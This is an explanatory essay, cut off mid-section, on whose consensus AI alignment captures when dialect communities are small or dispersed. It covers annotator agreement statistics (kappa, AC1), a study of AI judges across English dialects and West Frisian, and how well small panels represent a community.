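# Whose Consensus Should an AI Align To When a Community Is Small or Dispersed?

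## What does it mean to align a model to a human consensus?

Aligning an AI system means getting it to behave as people want. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, developers do much of this work using human judgement. People mark a model's outputs as good or bad, or pick the better of two, and developers train the model to produce more of what these judges prefer. Developers also test whether judges like the model's answers, or whether its verdicts match theirs. The "human consensus" is the verdict that results from counting the judges' votes.

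A consensus often rests on only three votes. That may be enough when almost any adult could answer the question. Three votes are weaker evidence when the question concerns a dialect with few speakers, a minority language or a community scattered across several countries. Judges are hard to find in these cases and may disagree, and a larger population's verdict can end up replacing theirs.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Empty Signifier Problem* that nearly everyone can endorse "alignment" because the word has no fixed meaning until someone chooses which traits of a model to measure, how to define them and who interprets the definitions.

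### One item, from prompt to label

In *The Hrunting of AI*, Li and de Wynter (2026) applied what they call the standard pipeline to four dialects of English and to West Frisian, a language of the Netherlands. They first drew 1,000 prompts from existing American English collections (school maths problems, coding tasks, cooking questions, ordinary chat) and adapted them to each dialect. A language model then answered each prompt, with the scoring rules included in its instructions.

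Three native speakers supplied by an annotation company answered six yes/no questions about each output. Is it in the right dialect? Is it culturally accurate and sensible, with an explanation? Is any code correct? Is the grammar correct? Is the text complete? Does it follow the prompt exactly? The majority answer decided each question. Outputs that passed all six got the label 1, and all others got 0.

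Suppose a prompt in Cornish English asks for a saffron bun recipe. One judge thinks the reply sounds Scottish and fails it only on dialect. Another objects to the American cup measures and fails it on culture. The third fails it for a grammar mistake. Each question still gets at least two passes, so the reply passes all six and scores 1. But each judge found a fault that should have failed the reply under the rubric, so if the researchers had asked each judge for one overall verdict and counted those, all three would have rejected it.

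The label then goes into both training and testing. Li and de Wynter used four fifths of their labelled items to train a small model, Qwen3 8B, as an AI judge, which rates outputs in place of a person. They tested it on the remaining fifth and checked how often other models' verdicts matched the human labels. Companies that train chatbots more often ask people to compare two outputs, fit a reward model to predict those choices, and use its scores to train the chatbot. In either case, the data usually record only one verdict per item, not whether the vote was three to nil or two to one.

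### Recruitment, instructions and the counting rule

Researchers call the labels they treat as correct the "ground truth". Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every ground truth through a series of choices, and that different choices would have produced a different one. One of their examples is a widely used dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its creator labeled mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous, and the dataset no longer shows which ones those were.

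A consensus among judges depends first on who is recruited. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 on the preferences of 40 contractors, and its researchers conceded, in a passage quoted by Högberg and colleagues, that the group was "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" whom the model would affect. Recruiting more people may not solve the problem. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) note in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, are younger and more likely to be white than the US population. They add that projects often set no limit on how much one person may label, so a dataset can mainly reflect the opinions of its busiest workers. Outsiders can rarely check any of this. After 2022, the developers of major models almost stopped reporting who their annotators were, according to an analysis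 cited by Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) in *Position*.

Instructions matter at least as much. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) reports an experiment in which three groups of 20 people judged whether the same 200 posts were hateful. In the group that answered from personal feeling, pairs of judges agreed 74% of the time on average, or 0.20 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In the group that followed detailed guidelines, they agreed 94% of the time, or 0.78. A control group without the detailed guidelines scored 0.15. A project can therefore produce a consensus by writing more detailed guidelines. The high agreement shows that 20 people applied the same rules in the same way, but it doesn't show whether any of them believed the rules were right.

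Kirk and colleagues found both approaches in the work of AI companies. Google gave the judges of its LaMDA chatbot detailed definitions of "safety" derived from its own AI principles. Anthropic, in early work on helpful and harmless assistants, mostly let its crowdworkers decide what those words meant. A minority can lose out either way, because a company's definitions may contradict its view or a majority of crowdworkers may outvote it.

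When the judgments are then counted, a majority vote treats an outvoted judge as mistaken, even if that judge knows more about the matter than the others. Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which majority labels agreed disproportionately with white annotators. They also note that when fewer judges see each item, it is less likely that any of them has the relevant background.

### Agreement among people, and agreement with a model

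Human-human agreement is easy to confuse with model-human agreement. The first is how often the judges agree with one another, and so how far a consensus exists. The second is how often a model's verdict matches the human one, which is usually the majority label.

Li and de Wynter point out that model-human agreement should in theory be able to approach 1 even where human-human agreement does not. For example, three judges answering a yes/no question always produce a majority. If they split two to one on every item in a test, a pair of judges agrees on only a third of the items on average, and the average judge matches the majority label two times in three. A model that reproduces the majority label every time scores 100%, so it counts as perfectly aligned with the consensus even though one of the three judges dissented on each item.

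Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, likewise caution that agreement among judges does not by itself prove the labels valid or limit how high a model can score. Agreement among judges and model scores may still rise and fall together, as they did across the English dialects Li and de Wynter studied, but this needs an explanation because the definitions don't require it.

### Correcting agreement for chance

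Two judges who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither of them reads the outputs. Researchers therefore tend to report a coefficient of the form

(Pa − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Pa is the share of items on which the judges agreed and Pe is the share on which chance alone would have made them agree. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the chance level gives 0. The trouble is that nobody observes Pe. It has to come from some model of what judging by chance would look like, and the two coefficients that matter most here use very different models.

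Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, takes each judge's share of "yes" verdicts, p1 and p2, and supposes that the judges keep those shares but vote independently of each other:

Pe = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed the alternative known as AC1. It has the same outer form, AC1 = (Pa − Pe)/(1 − Pe), but with

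Pe = 2q(1 − q)

where q is the average of the two judges' shares of "yes". Gwet's reasoning is that a judge knows the answer for some items and in effect tosses a coin for the others. When at least one judge is tossing a coin, the two agree half the time. How often that happens is unknown, so Gwet approximates it by 4q(1 − q), which equals 1 when "yes" and "no" are evenly balanced, as coin tosses would make them, and 0 when every verdict is the same. Half of 4q(1 − q) is 2q(1 − q).

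Suppose two judges rate 100 outputs. Both approve 90, and each approves a different five of the other 10. Each judge has approved 95, so q is 0.95, and they agree on 90, so Pa is 0.90.

For kappa, Pe = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and the coefficient is (0.90 − 0.905)/0.095, or about −0.05, which indicates no agreement beyond chance. For AC1, calculated from the same votes, Pe = 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and the coefficient is (0.90 − 0.095)/0.905, or about 0.89, which indicates excellent agreement.

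What drives the gap is how one-sided the labels are. If the judges still split on 10 outputs, five each way, but approve 45 together and reject 45 together, it vanishes:

| | One-sided labels | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve / both reject / split | 90 / 0 / 10 | 45 / 45 / 10 |
| Raw agreement (Pa) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pe for kappa | 0.905 | 0.50 |
| Pe for AC1 | 0.095 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
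| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Lopsided labels are common in real data. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) describes two clinicians who agreed that nine of ten patients did not have a particular personality disorder and disagreed on the tenth. Kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. Kappa is always 0 when one judge gives the same answer throughout and the other does not. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of people's online comments about AI harms, also reports kappa as low as 0.000 on some tasks. It attributes this to a known quirk of the statistic and relies on raw agreement and AC1, both of which were high.

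Vach and Gerke (2023) argue in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that kappa is not simply broken. They observe that AC1 subtracts 2q(1 − q) from the rate of agreement, which is odd because 2q(1 − q) is the rate at which two independent judges with the same habits would *disagree*. They also show that AC1 can be high even when agreement is as low as the judges' rejection rates allow. The 100 outputs above are such a case. Each judge rejected five outputs and they never rejected the same one, so they disagreed on ten, the most possible.

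Whether to rely on raw agreement or kappa depends on what the judging is for. The 90 joint approvals are some evidence if the aim is to confirm that most outputs are acceptable. Kappa is the better measure if the aim is to catch bad outputs, because these judges have no shared idea of what a bad output is. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, and publishing the raw agreement and the share of each label next to it.

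Verbal grades for these coefficients also need care. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values above 0.80 are "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the cut-offs were arbitrary. Vach and Gerke object to applying the scale to AC1 at all, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa on the same votes. Li and de Wynter, however, use AC1 as their main agreement measure and interpret it as one would kappa.

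### Small and dispersed communities

Cornish English, the English of Cornwall in south-west England (Cornish itself is a Celtic language), is spoken by a small community. Li and de Wynter estimate that it has between about 100,000 and 570,000 speakers. The lower figure is the number of people who gave their national identity as Cornish in the 2021 census, and the upper figure is the population of Cornwall, so neither is a count of speakers. A project can hire far fewer speakers than that as judges.

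Speakers of African-American Vernacular English face a different problem. Estimates reach more than 30 million urban speakers and several million rural ones, but they live among a much larger population that speaks other kinds of English. A project that recruits "Americans" will therefore get a panel on which they are outnumbered. They are a dispersed community, like a diaspora or the users of a sign language. A community can also be both small and dispersed, in which case there are few judges and no single place has many of them.

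### Language, culture and values

The quality being judged also varies, and a single score can hide the difference. If someone asks a chatbot, in dialect, whether to move an ageing parent into a care home, judges could assess whether the reply is good dialect that a speaker would really use. They could also assess whether it fits the place, with the right institutions, the right money and a realistic idea of what families there do. Or they could assess whether it gives the right weight to duty towards a parent compared with having a life of one's own.

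Different people have authority over language, culture and values. Fluent speakers can judge the language, even if they left long ago. Judging cultural fit requires someone who knows how people live there now, perhaps a neighbour who speaks the dialect badly. On values, who will live with the consequences matters more than fluency, which gives nobody a better claim. Li and de Wynter's rubric has separate questions on language and culture, though the culture question also covers whether the argument makes sense. The final label combines all of these, so a 0 does not show whether the grammar or the measuring units were wrong.

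### How disagreement became information

For decades, the people who built language datasets treated disagreement among judges as noise. They tightened the guidelines, took a majority vote, and sometimes discarded the items on which judges differed most. That is reasonable enough for a question such as whether a picture contains a bird, though Fleisig and colleagues mention that even there people differ over whether a picture of a bird counts.

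Doubts about the idea of a single truth grew in the 2010s. Aroyo and Welty argued against it in 2015. In 2019 Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, which many had taken for an objective task, and found plausible variation in at least a fifth of their data. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gave the phenomenon its current name. Human label variation covers plausible differences, which arise when an item is ambiguous, opinions differ, or several answers are right. It excludes errors, such as slips of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all hold. One practical result is the soft label, a training target that records the share of judges who gave each answer.

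*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) calls the idea established for subjective tasks. Xu and colleagues go further and would preserve variation as an end in itself because, they argue, it embodies the plurality of human values. That is a moral position, and evidence about model performance cannot settle it. They do have evidence that genuine variation exists. In two collections of human preferences, over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Yet most papers that train on varied labels still test against a single majority label, a complaint Plank made in 2022 and Fleisig and colleagues repeated two years later.

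Variation and error are also harder to separate in practice than to define. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical method that traces labels to several sources, including the item's difficulty, the judge's bias and momentary noise. With many judges and repeated items, it can be possible to separate such sources. But if three speakers of Cornish English split two to one, the dissenter may have misread the sentence or may come from a village where people say it differently, and the vote alone can't show which.

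## What happens when a dialect has few available judges?

Three native speakers who judged chatbot replies in Cornish English agreed with one another much less than the judges of Yorkshire English did. AI judges also matched the Cornish majority verdict much less often. Li and de Wynter found this pattern across four English dialects. In their view, a small dialect has few speakers who can act as judges, and those speakers have no settled standard to judge by, so their labels are too inconsistent to teach a model what good use of the dialect looks like.

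The measurements are valuable, partly because hardly anyone else has made them. Li and de Wynter found 74 papers from 2024 and 2025 that tested language models on dialects. More than half dealt with Arabic, and none covered a dialect of British English. The explanation is less certain than the measurements, and part of the pattern may come from how the researchers scored the judges.

### Output quality in five varieties

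The experiment covered Cornish English, Yorkshire English, Geordie (the dialect of Tyneside in north-east England), African-American Vernacular English (AAVE) and West Frisian. West Frisian was the control because it is closely related to English but is a separate language with its own written standard.

About a quarter of the 1,000 prompts asked for computer code. A language model rewrote each prompt in each variety, and people corrected the results. A stiff question about how people perceive English spoken with an Italian accent became "What y'all think of Italian accents?" in AAVE.

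Four models answered the prompts, and the judges marked the answers on the six-question rubric. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that passed and the agreement among the human judges (AC1).

| Variety | Human AC1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAVE | 0.98 | 96.4 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 79.8 |
| Yorkshire | 0.96 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.2 |
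| Geordie | 0.67 | 71.0 | 53.3 | 64.4 | 56.0 |
| West Frisian | 0.61 | 39.0 | 25.9 | 38.6 | 7.2 |
| Cornish | 0.51 | 58.3 | 29.3 | 55.1 | 18.7 |

Judges of Cornish English most often complained that the model had answered in the wrong variety, often in Cornish, the Celtic language. West Frisian judges complained of answers in Dutch and noted grammatical errors more than a thousand times. Both Geordie and Cornish English answers contained Scottish or northern English words that didn't belong there. Coding was the weakest task almost everywhere, and only 7.7% of Qwen3's coding answers in Cornish English passed.

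The high marks for AAVE surprised Li and de Wynter, because earlier studies had found that models handle it badly. They point out that they told the model to speak only the dialect, which few real users would do. Yorkshire and Geordie are also linguistically close, so the large gap between their marks is odd if the difficulty lies in the dialects themselves.

### How often AI judges matched the majority

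Li and de Wynter then used five models as judges and compared their verdicts with the human majority labels. The next table gives accuracy, the percentage of verdicts that matched, followed by F1. F1 measures how well a judge picks out good answers, with both missed good answers and accepted bad ones lowering the score.

| Variety | Average | Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
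| AAVE | 83.7 / 90.6 | 74.7 / 84.6 | 86.0 / 92.0 | 90.9 / 95.1 | 85.0 / 91.5 | 81.9 / 89.8 |
| Yorkshire | 79.6 / 87.9 | 71.3 / 82.8 | 87.2 / 93.0 | 91.0 / 95.2 | 86.6 / 92.7 | 62.1 / 75.9 |
| West Frisian | 76.6 / 78.8 | 82.7 / 83.7 | 79.6 / 78.5 | 78.5 / 81.3 | 68.0 / 72.0 | 74.4 / 78.4 |
| Geordie | 59.7 / 70.8 | 57.3 / 64.4 | 59.7 / 71.8 | 61.7 / 74.4 | 60.1 / 72.8 | 59.7 / 70.5 |
| Cornish | 55.5 / 49.2 | 60.5 / 60.8 | 54.2 / 0.0 | 54.7 / 60.2 | 54.2 / 62.2 | 54.0 / 62.7 |

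Across the four English dialects, the AI judges' average accuracy falls in the same order as agreement among human judges, from AAVE down to Cornish. West Frisian doesn't fit this pattern, because its human judges agreed slightly less than the Geordie judges did, but the AI judges were 17 points more accurate on West Frisian than on Geordie.

Changing the instructions made little difference. The researchers tried asking for a bare verdict, a verdict with reasons, and separate answers to the six questions. Asking for a bare verdict worked about as well as any other approach, and putting each question to the model separately lowered accuracy by about five points on average. Showing the model twenty worked examples was no better than showing it five.

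The separate questions show where the AI judges were weak. They agreed well with the human labels on whether a text had been cut off (average AC1 of 0.93) and fairly well on whether it was correct (0.78). They did worst on whether the text was in the right variety (0.66) and whether its grammar was right (0.65), the questions that most need a speaker of the dialect.

### Training a judge for Cornish English

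A model that judges badly might improve with training, so Li and de Wynter fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, continuing its training on examples of the task. They kept back about 200 labelled answers per variety for testing. For Cornish English, they tried three kinds of training.

Supervised fine-tuning on the human labels trained the model on answers paired with the correct verdicts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to train the model to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. In the remaining method, the AI judge that had done best on the variety produced and labelled 1,000 synthetic examples, and Qwen3 learned from those.

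| Cornish judge | Accuracy | F1 | AC1 with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, single verdict | 55.2 | 63.7 | 0.15 |
| Human labels, single verdict | 70.0 | 67.0 | 0.40 |
| DPO, single verdict | 52.7 | 63.4 | 0.13 |
| Untrained, question by question | 55.7 | 64.3 | 0.16 |
| Synthetic data, question by question | 46.3 | 60.9 | 0.06 |

Training on human labels raised the judge's AC1 by 0.25. Li and de Wynter report that DPO lowered AC1 by 0.27 and synthetic data lowered it by 0.10, but they measure the DPO drop from the judge trained on human labels and the synthetic data drop from the untrained model. Compared with the untrained model, DPO made almost no difference, since a drop of 2.5 points on about 200 answers is five answers. Synthetic data made the judge clearly worse.

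Synthetic data raised AC1 by 0.10 in Yorkshire English and 0.09 in West Frisian, though human labels did better in both. It failed in Cornish English, the variety that most needed a substitute for human labels, which is discouraging for communities with few judges. This pattern makes sense if the method passes on the labelling model's existing ability. No available model judged Cornish English well, so the synthetic examples probably trained Qwen3 to repeat another model's mistakes.

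Some of the gain from human labels may have little to do with Cornish English. Accuracy on Cornish coding answers rose by 34.7 points, and since coding made up about a quarter of the prompts, that accounts for roughly nine of the 15 points gained overall. The human judges had failed about three quarters of the Cornish coding answers, so a model could have achieved much of the improvement by learning that coding answers usually fail. The model did learn something about the dialect, though. When the researchers trained a judge for each question, AC1 rose by 0.13 on whether an answer was in the right variety, but by only 0.04 on grammar.

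### The explanation from scarcity

Li and de Wynter offer two reasons for the pattern, one of which is scarcity. With few annotators available, they argue, there is less agreement on the dialect's standard form, including its spelling. Judgements of quality then vary more, and a model can't learn subtle linguistic cues from them. Scarcity also means that the model's original training included little of the dialect.

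The other reason is that dialects differ from standard English in small ways. The researchers counted how many character changes separated each adapted prompt from its American original. In West Frisian, answers got worse as that number grew, but in the English dialects it did not predict answer quality. They infer that a separate language gives a model distinct patterns to work with, while a dialect leaves more room for ambiguity.

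Some of this is plausible, but we can't tell from the experiment whether a shortage of judges causes disagreement, because every variety had three judges. AC1 is in effect an average over pairs of judges, so adding judges would make the figure steadier but wouldn't systematically raise or lower it. Scarcity could still matter indirectly, for example if an annotation company with few Cornish applicants accepts people who barely speak the dialect, but nobody measured that. Li and de Wynter accept that more annotators might have given different results. They reply, fairly, that people working on small dialects won't have more annotators either, but this doesn't establish what causes the disagreement.

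The four dialects do rank in the same order by number of speakers as by agreement. Li and de Wynter estimate over 30 million speakers for AAVE, at most 5.5 million for Yorkshire, about 800,000 for Geordie, and between 100,000 and 570,000 for Cornish English. But four dialects would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 24. The Yorkshire figure also counts the region's whole population, because the census doesn't ask about dialect.

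The lack of a settled standard explains even less. Yorkshire English has no official spelling, and Li and de Wynter describe it as a collection of dialects, yet its judges reached 0.96. West Frisian has a standard form and official status, but its judges reached only 0.61.

Geordie and West Frisian are the best pair for testing whether disagreement among people makes AI judges weak. Human agreement was similar, at 0.67 in Geordie and 0.61 in West Frisian, but the best AI judge was right 62% of the time in Geordie and 83% in West Frisian. So human agreement of about 0.6 doesn't prevent an AI judge from doing well. Li and de Wynter suggest that West Frisian has a larger presence online, which would have given the models more exposure to it. If so, exposure explains much of the gap, and disagreement among human judges may explain little of it.

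### Comparison with a judge that never changes its verdict

A simpler explanation for the high scores in AAVE and Yorkshire English is that nearly all the answers in those dialects were good. Going by the four models' average pass rates, a judge that approved every answer would have been right about 92% of the time in AAVE and 97% in Yorkshire English, while the best AI judge scored 91% in both.

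This comparison depends on the share of good answers in the set the AI judges rated, which may differ from the share in the table of pass rates. GPT-5 mini's strange result for Cornish English, an F1 of zero with 54.2% accuracy, is a reason to check. Li and de Wynter don't report the share for the judged set, but accuracy and F1 together limit what it can be.

Let T be the percentage of all answers that a judge correctly passes, and E the percentage it gets wrong. By definition, with F1 written as a fraction,

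F1 = 2T / (2T + E), so T = F1 × E / (2(1 − F1))

The true share of good answers is at least T and at most T + E. It would equal T + E if every error were a good answer that the judge had failed.

In Cornish English, Phi-4 was wrong on 46.0% of answers and had an F1 of 0.627. Together, these figures imply that it correctly passed about 39% of the answers, so at least 39% were good. GPT-5 mini had an F1 of zero, which means it correctly passed none, and it was wrong on 45.8%, so at most 46% were good. If both models rated the same set, between 39% and 46% of the answers were good, and a judge that failed every answer would have been right on 54% to 61% of them. The average Cornish pass rate of about 40% is within the range for good answers, so GPT-5 mini's result doesn't contradict the other table, and the model probably failed almost every answer.

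The same calculation for the other varieties, using all five AI judges and allowing for rounding, gives these ranges:

| Variety | Average pass rate in the human labels | Possible share of good answers in the judged set | Accuracy of a judge with one fixed verdict | Average AI judge | Best AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAVE | 92% | 87–95% | 87–95% | 83.7% | 90.9% |
| Yorkshire | 97% | 88–98% | 88–98% | 79.6% | 91.0% |
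| Geordie | 61% | 55–82% | 55–82% | 59.7% | 61.7% |
| Cornish | 40% | 39–46% | 54–61% | 55.5% | 60.5% |
| West Frisian | 28% | 46–58% | 50–58% | 76.6% | 82.7% |

West Frisian is the only variety in which the AI judges clearly did better than they would have by giving the same verdict every time. In AAVE and Yorkshire English, where they looked strongest, their average accuracy was lower than if they had approved everything. In Geordie and Cornish English, they did about as well as they would have by repeating one verdict, although the range for Geordie is too wide to be sure.

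At least 46% of the judged answers in the West Frisian row must have been good, but the best of the four models produced only 39% good answers, so no mixture of their outputs could reach 46%. Either the AI judges rated a different set of answers or one of the published tables contains an error. The West Frisian result is the exception that most weakens the scarcity explanation, but because of this discrepancy it is also the result that most needs checking against the released data.

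An AI judge that scores lower than simply approving every answer may still have learned something. It may catch some bad answers while rejecting many good ones, which can be worthwhile if the aim is to find faults. But when nearly all the answers are good, a judge can score high on accuracy, F1 and AC1 by approving almost everything, so high scores are poor evidence of skill.

The difficulty is clearer after fine-tuning on human labels. The fine-tuned AAVE judge had an accuracy of 91.6%, an F1 of 95.6 and an AC1 of 0.91, which are exactly the scores it would get by approving every answer in a set where 91.6% were good. The Yorkshire judge's scores of 96.0%, 98.0 and 0.96 are likewise what it would get by approving every answer if 96% were good. Both models may simply have learned to approve everything. The Cornish judge can't have done that, because it scored 70% on its test answers, and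 giving them all the same verdict would have scored at most about 61%. Training most clearly taught a judge to tell good answers from bad in Cornish, the dialect with the least human agreement.

One-sided labels also affect agreement among people. Suppose three judges each reject a random 2% of answers without reading any of them. Any two of them will agree about 96% of the time, and their AC1 will be 0.96, the same as the Yorkshire panel's. The Yorkshire judges weren't voting at random, because a majority of them failed about 3% of the answers, and random rejections would coincide on fewer than 1% even across all six questions. Still, an AC1 of 0.96 doesn't show that they shared a precise idea of good Yorkshire English, because they may have had very little to disagree about.

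The quality of the answers could therefore explain the pattern. When a model writes a dialect well, the human judges approve nearly every answer, so they agree with each other, and an AI judge that tends to approve answers looks accurate. When the model writes the dialect badly, the human judges have to decide how bad an answer must be to fail, and they differ. Human agreement and AI accuracy would then rise and fall together without either causing the other. Giving the judges equal numbers of good and bad answers in every variety would help separate the two explanations, as would asking them to judge texts written by speakers.

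### Newer models

Li and de Wynter tested models released in 2024 and 2025, and they warn that newer releases may make some of their results outdated. The AI judges' scores are the most likely to change, but the human agreement figures could change too if they depend on the quality of the answers. If a newer model wrote good Cornish English, the same three judges would have fewer doubtful cases, and their AC1 might rise with no change in the number of speakers or judges. Repeating the experiment with a current model and the original judges would therefore be a good test of the scarcity explanation.

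Evidence from somewhat newer models comes from a translation study in Bangladesh. In *5-DIALECTS-BN*, Jawad, Jim and colleagues (2026) collected 6,000 sentences in five regional dialects of Bangla and asked several models to translate them into English. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human-approved translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 3 Flash scored 46.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.0. Mistral-7B, a small older model, rose from 16.2 to 73.6 after training on 160 examples per dialect.

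Some of that jump may reflect the model learning the style of the approved translations, and translating a sentence is a different skill from judging one. But the result fits the Cornish one, and it is encouraging that a modest amount of data from native speakers did what a more capable general model could not. *INDIC-DIALECT* (Sharma, Ravikiran and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for identifying dialects of Hindi and Odia, an Indian language with about 45 million speakers. General chatbots had an F1 score of 19.6, while a smaller model trained on the dialects reached 89.8.

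### Agreement in large and small varieties

Judges can disagree about a dialect even when it has many speakers, so a small population can't be the only cause of disagreement. In *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026), judges of Australian English hardly agreed at all, even though it is the everyday language of a country of more than 25 million people.

Painter and colleagues wanted models to write in Australian, Indian and Northern British English. They trained three small models on a corpus of 18 national and regional varieties. Some versions then learned from ordinary chatbot answers, and others from similar answers that a rule-based program had converted into dialect. Two native or near-native speakers of each variety then made four comparisons between versions of one of the models, choosing the answer that sounded more dialectal for each of 25 everyday prompts.

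Average agreement between judges (AC1) was 0.02 for Australian English, about 0.1 for Indian English and 0.44 for Northern British English. In one comparison, Australian judges asked to pick the most dialectal of three answers made the same choice 24% of the time, less than the 33% expected from two people choosing at random.

The Australian judges may have barely agreed because the answers contained few dialect features. A separate program found recognisable features in only 3.3% of the Australian answers. But it found them in 38% of the Indian answers, and the judges of those answers barely agreed either. All of these figures are rough, because each comparison used only two judges and 25 prompts. Asking which answer sounds more dialectal is also different from asking whether an answer passes, so an AC1 of 0.02 here doesn't mean that Australians are worse judges than Cornish speakers. The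 study does show that a large population and a well-established variety don't guarantee a consensus.

Painter and colleagues also gave the same comparisons to Phi-4. One comparison was between a version trained specifically for the judges' variety and a version given dialect training that didn't target any particular variety. Phi-4 chose the specifically trained version every time. The Australian judges were divided and, if anything, leaned the other way, choosing that version 34% of the time, excluding ties.

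A written list of dialect features didn't replace speakers' judgment either, because a model can use many of those features in a sentence and still not sound like a real speaker. Part of the training rewarded models for using grammatical features that linguists have recorded in each variety. The method that scored highest on this reward was the one human judges least often chose as the most dialectal.

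Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, report high agreement in dialects with almost no presence on the web. They recruited two annotators and one expert for each of 11 dialects of Hindi and Odia. The annotators translated 1,000 sentences into each dialect. Two native speakers of each dialect worked independently on a trial 5% of the data, and Cohen's kappa averaged 0.89. Sharma and colleagues attribute this agreement to their guidelines, which told annotators to attend to natural expression, consistent spelling, local vocabulary, grammar, loanwords and the right social register.

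This is weaker evidence than it looks, because kappa compares choices between fixed categories and these annotators were writing translations. The paper doesn't name the categories, so it's unclear what the 0.89 measures. Guidelines can also create agreement by specifying what counts, as Röttger and colleagues showed with hateful posts. Even so, if two speakers of a little-documented dialect can follow the same spelling rules, some of the disagreement that Li and de Wynter attribute to small populations may arise because matters like spelling were left unsettled.

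The studies asked their judges such different things that their coefficients shouldn't go into a single ranking:

| Study | Judges compared | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and de Wynter | Three per variety | Whether an answer passes a six-part rubric | AC1 0.51 to 0.98 |
| Painter and colleagues | Two per variety | Which answer sounds more dialectal | AC1 0.02 to 0.44 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Two per dialect | Translations, categories not stated | Kappa 0.89 on average |
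| Jawad and colleagues | Two per sentence | Whether a sentence expresses an opinion | Kappa 0.74 to 0.83 |

In the Bangla study, annotators agreed most on the dialects with the least material. Barisal and Rangpur contributed 700 sentences each and had kappas of 0.83 and 0.82, while Chittagong contributed 1,900 and had a kappa of 0.74. The size of a collection reflects how much of the dialect appears online, so if scarcity lowered agreement, Chittagong should have had a higher kappa than the other two.

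Stricter selection may explain it. Native speakers threw out 46% of the candidate sentences for Barisal and 20% for Chittagong, which could have left Barisal with clearer examples. (The paper's own limitations section muddies this, because according to it nobody logged rejection rates by dialect during annotation.)

### Disagreement about which variety it is

Judges may understand a sentence and still disagree about which dialect it comes from. Jawad and colleagues saw this with Chittagong and Noakhali, neighbouring dialects in south-eastern Bangladesh. The dialects share many words and endings, so a given sentence can often pass as either, even though the two versions of a sentence usually look quite different and were identical only 0.1% of the time.

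Jawad and colleagues looked at whether distance from Standard Bangla could explain the disagreement instead. Noakhali is about as close to the standard as Barisal is, yet its kappa of 0.76 is nearer to Chittagong's 0.74 than to Barisal's 0.83. They conclude that the disagreement comes from having a similar neighboring dialect. Their evidence is indirect, because the kappas measure agreement on whether a sentence expresses an opinion, not on which dialect it belongs to.

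The same kind of doubt could easily have affected the Cornish panel. The first question on its rubric was whether the answer was in the right variety, and Li and de Wynter had told the models to write "West Country (Cornish) English". They describe the West Country dialect as a continuum that runs through Cornwall, Devon, Somerset and Bristol, but they count only people in Cornwall when estimating its number of speakers. A judge from Penzance, near the western tip of Cornwall, might fail an answer that sounds like Bristol speech, while another judge might take the label to cover the whole region and pass it. Both could be fluent and careful. Hiring ten more judges would give a better estimate of how often judges disagree, but it wouldn't settle which of these two is right.

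## How well can a handful of judges represent a community?

How much three judges can tell us about their community depends on whether they act as voters or informants. Voters give their own preferences, which may not match those of the rest of the community. Informants report on something the whole community shares, such as how to spell a word or who pays for a wedding. Unlike a voter stating her own preference, an informant can be mistaken, but a few good informants may settle a question on which a few voters would tell us very little.

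### Judges as voters

Suppose 60% of a community prefers answer A to answer B, and a project asks three randomly chosen members which they prefer. The majority will choose A if all three prefer it (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), so the probability of a majority for A is 64.8%. More than a third of such panels would therefore report the minority's preference as the community's consensus. Adding two more judges only raises the probability of a majority for A to 68.3%.

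| Share of the community preferring A | 3 judges return A | 5 judges | 9 judges | 25 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% | 84.6% |
| 75% | 84.4% | 89.6% | 95.1% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Three judges represent a community well if nearly everyone in it agrees, but a project usually doesn't know beforehand whether they do. A unanimous panel is weaker evidence of broad agreement than one might expect. If only 37% of a community approved of a reply, three randomly chosen members would still all approve of it about one time in 20.

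### More items or more people

It is easier to have three speakers judge another thousand items than to find a fourth speaker. The extra items help reduce the effect of slips of attention, but they mostly measure the same three people more precisely.

Suppose a project wants to know what share of a model's answers the community would pass. If n judges each rate m answers, the squared standard error of the estimate is roughly

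s²/n + e²/(n × m)

where s is how much pass rates vary from one person to another and e is the noise in a single verdict. Adding items shrinks the second term but leaves the first alone, because m doesn't appear in it.

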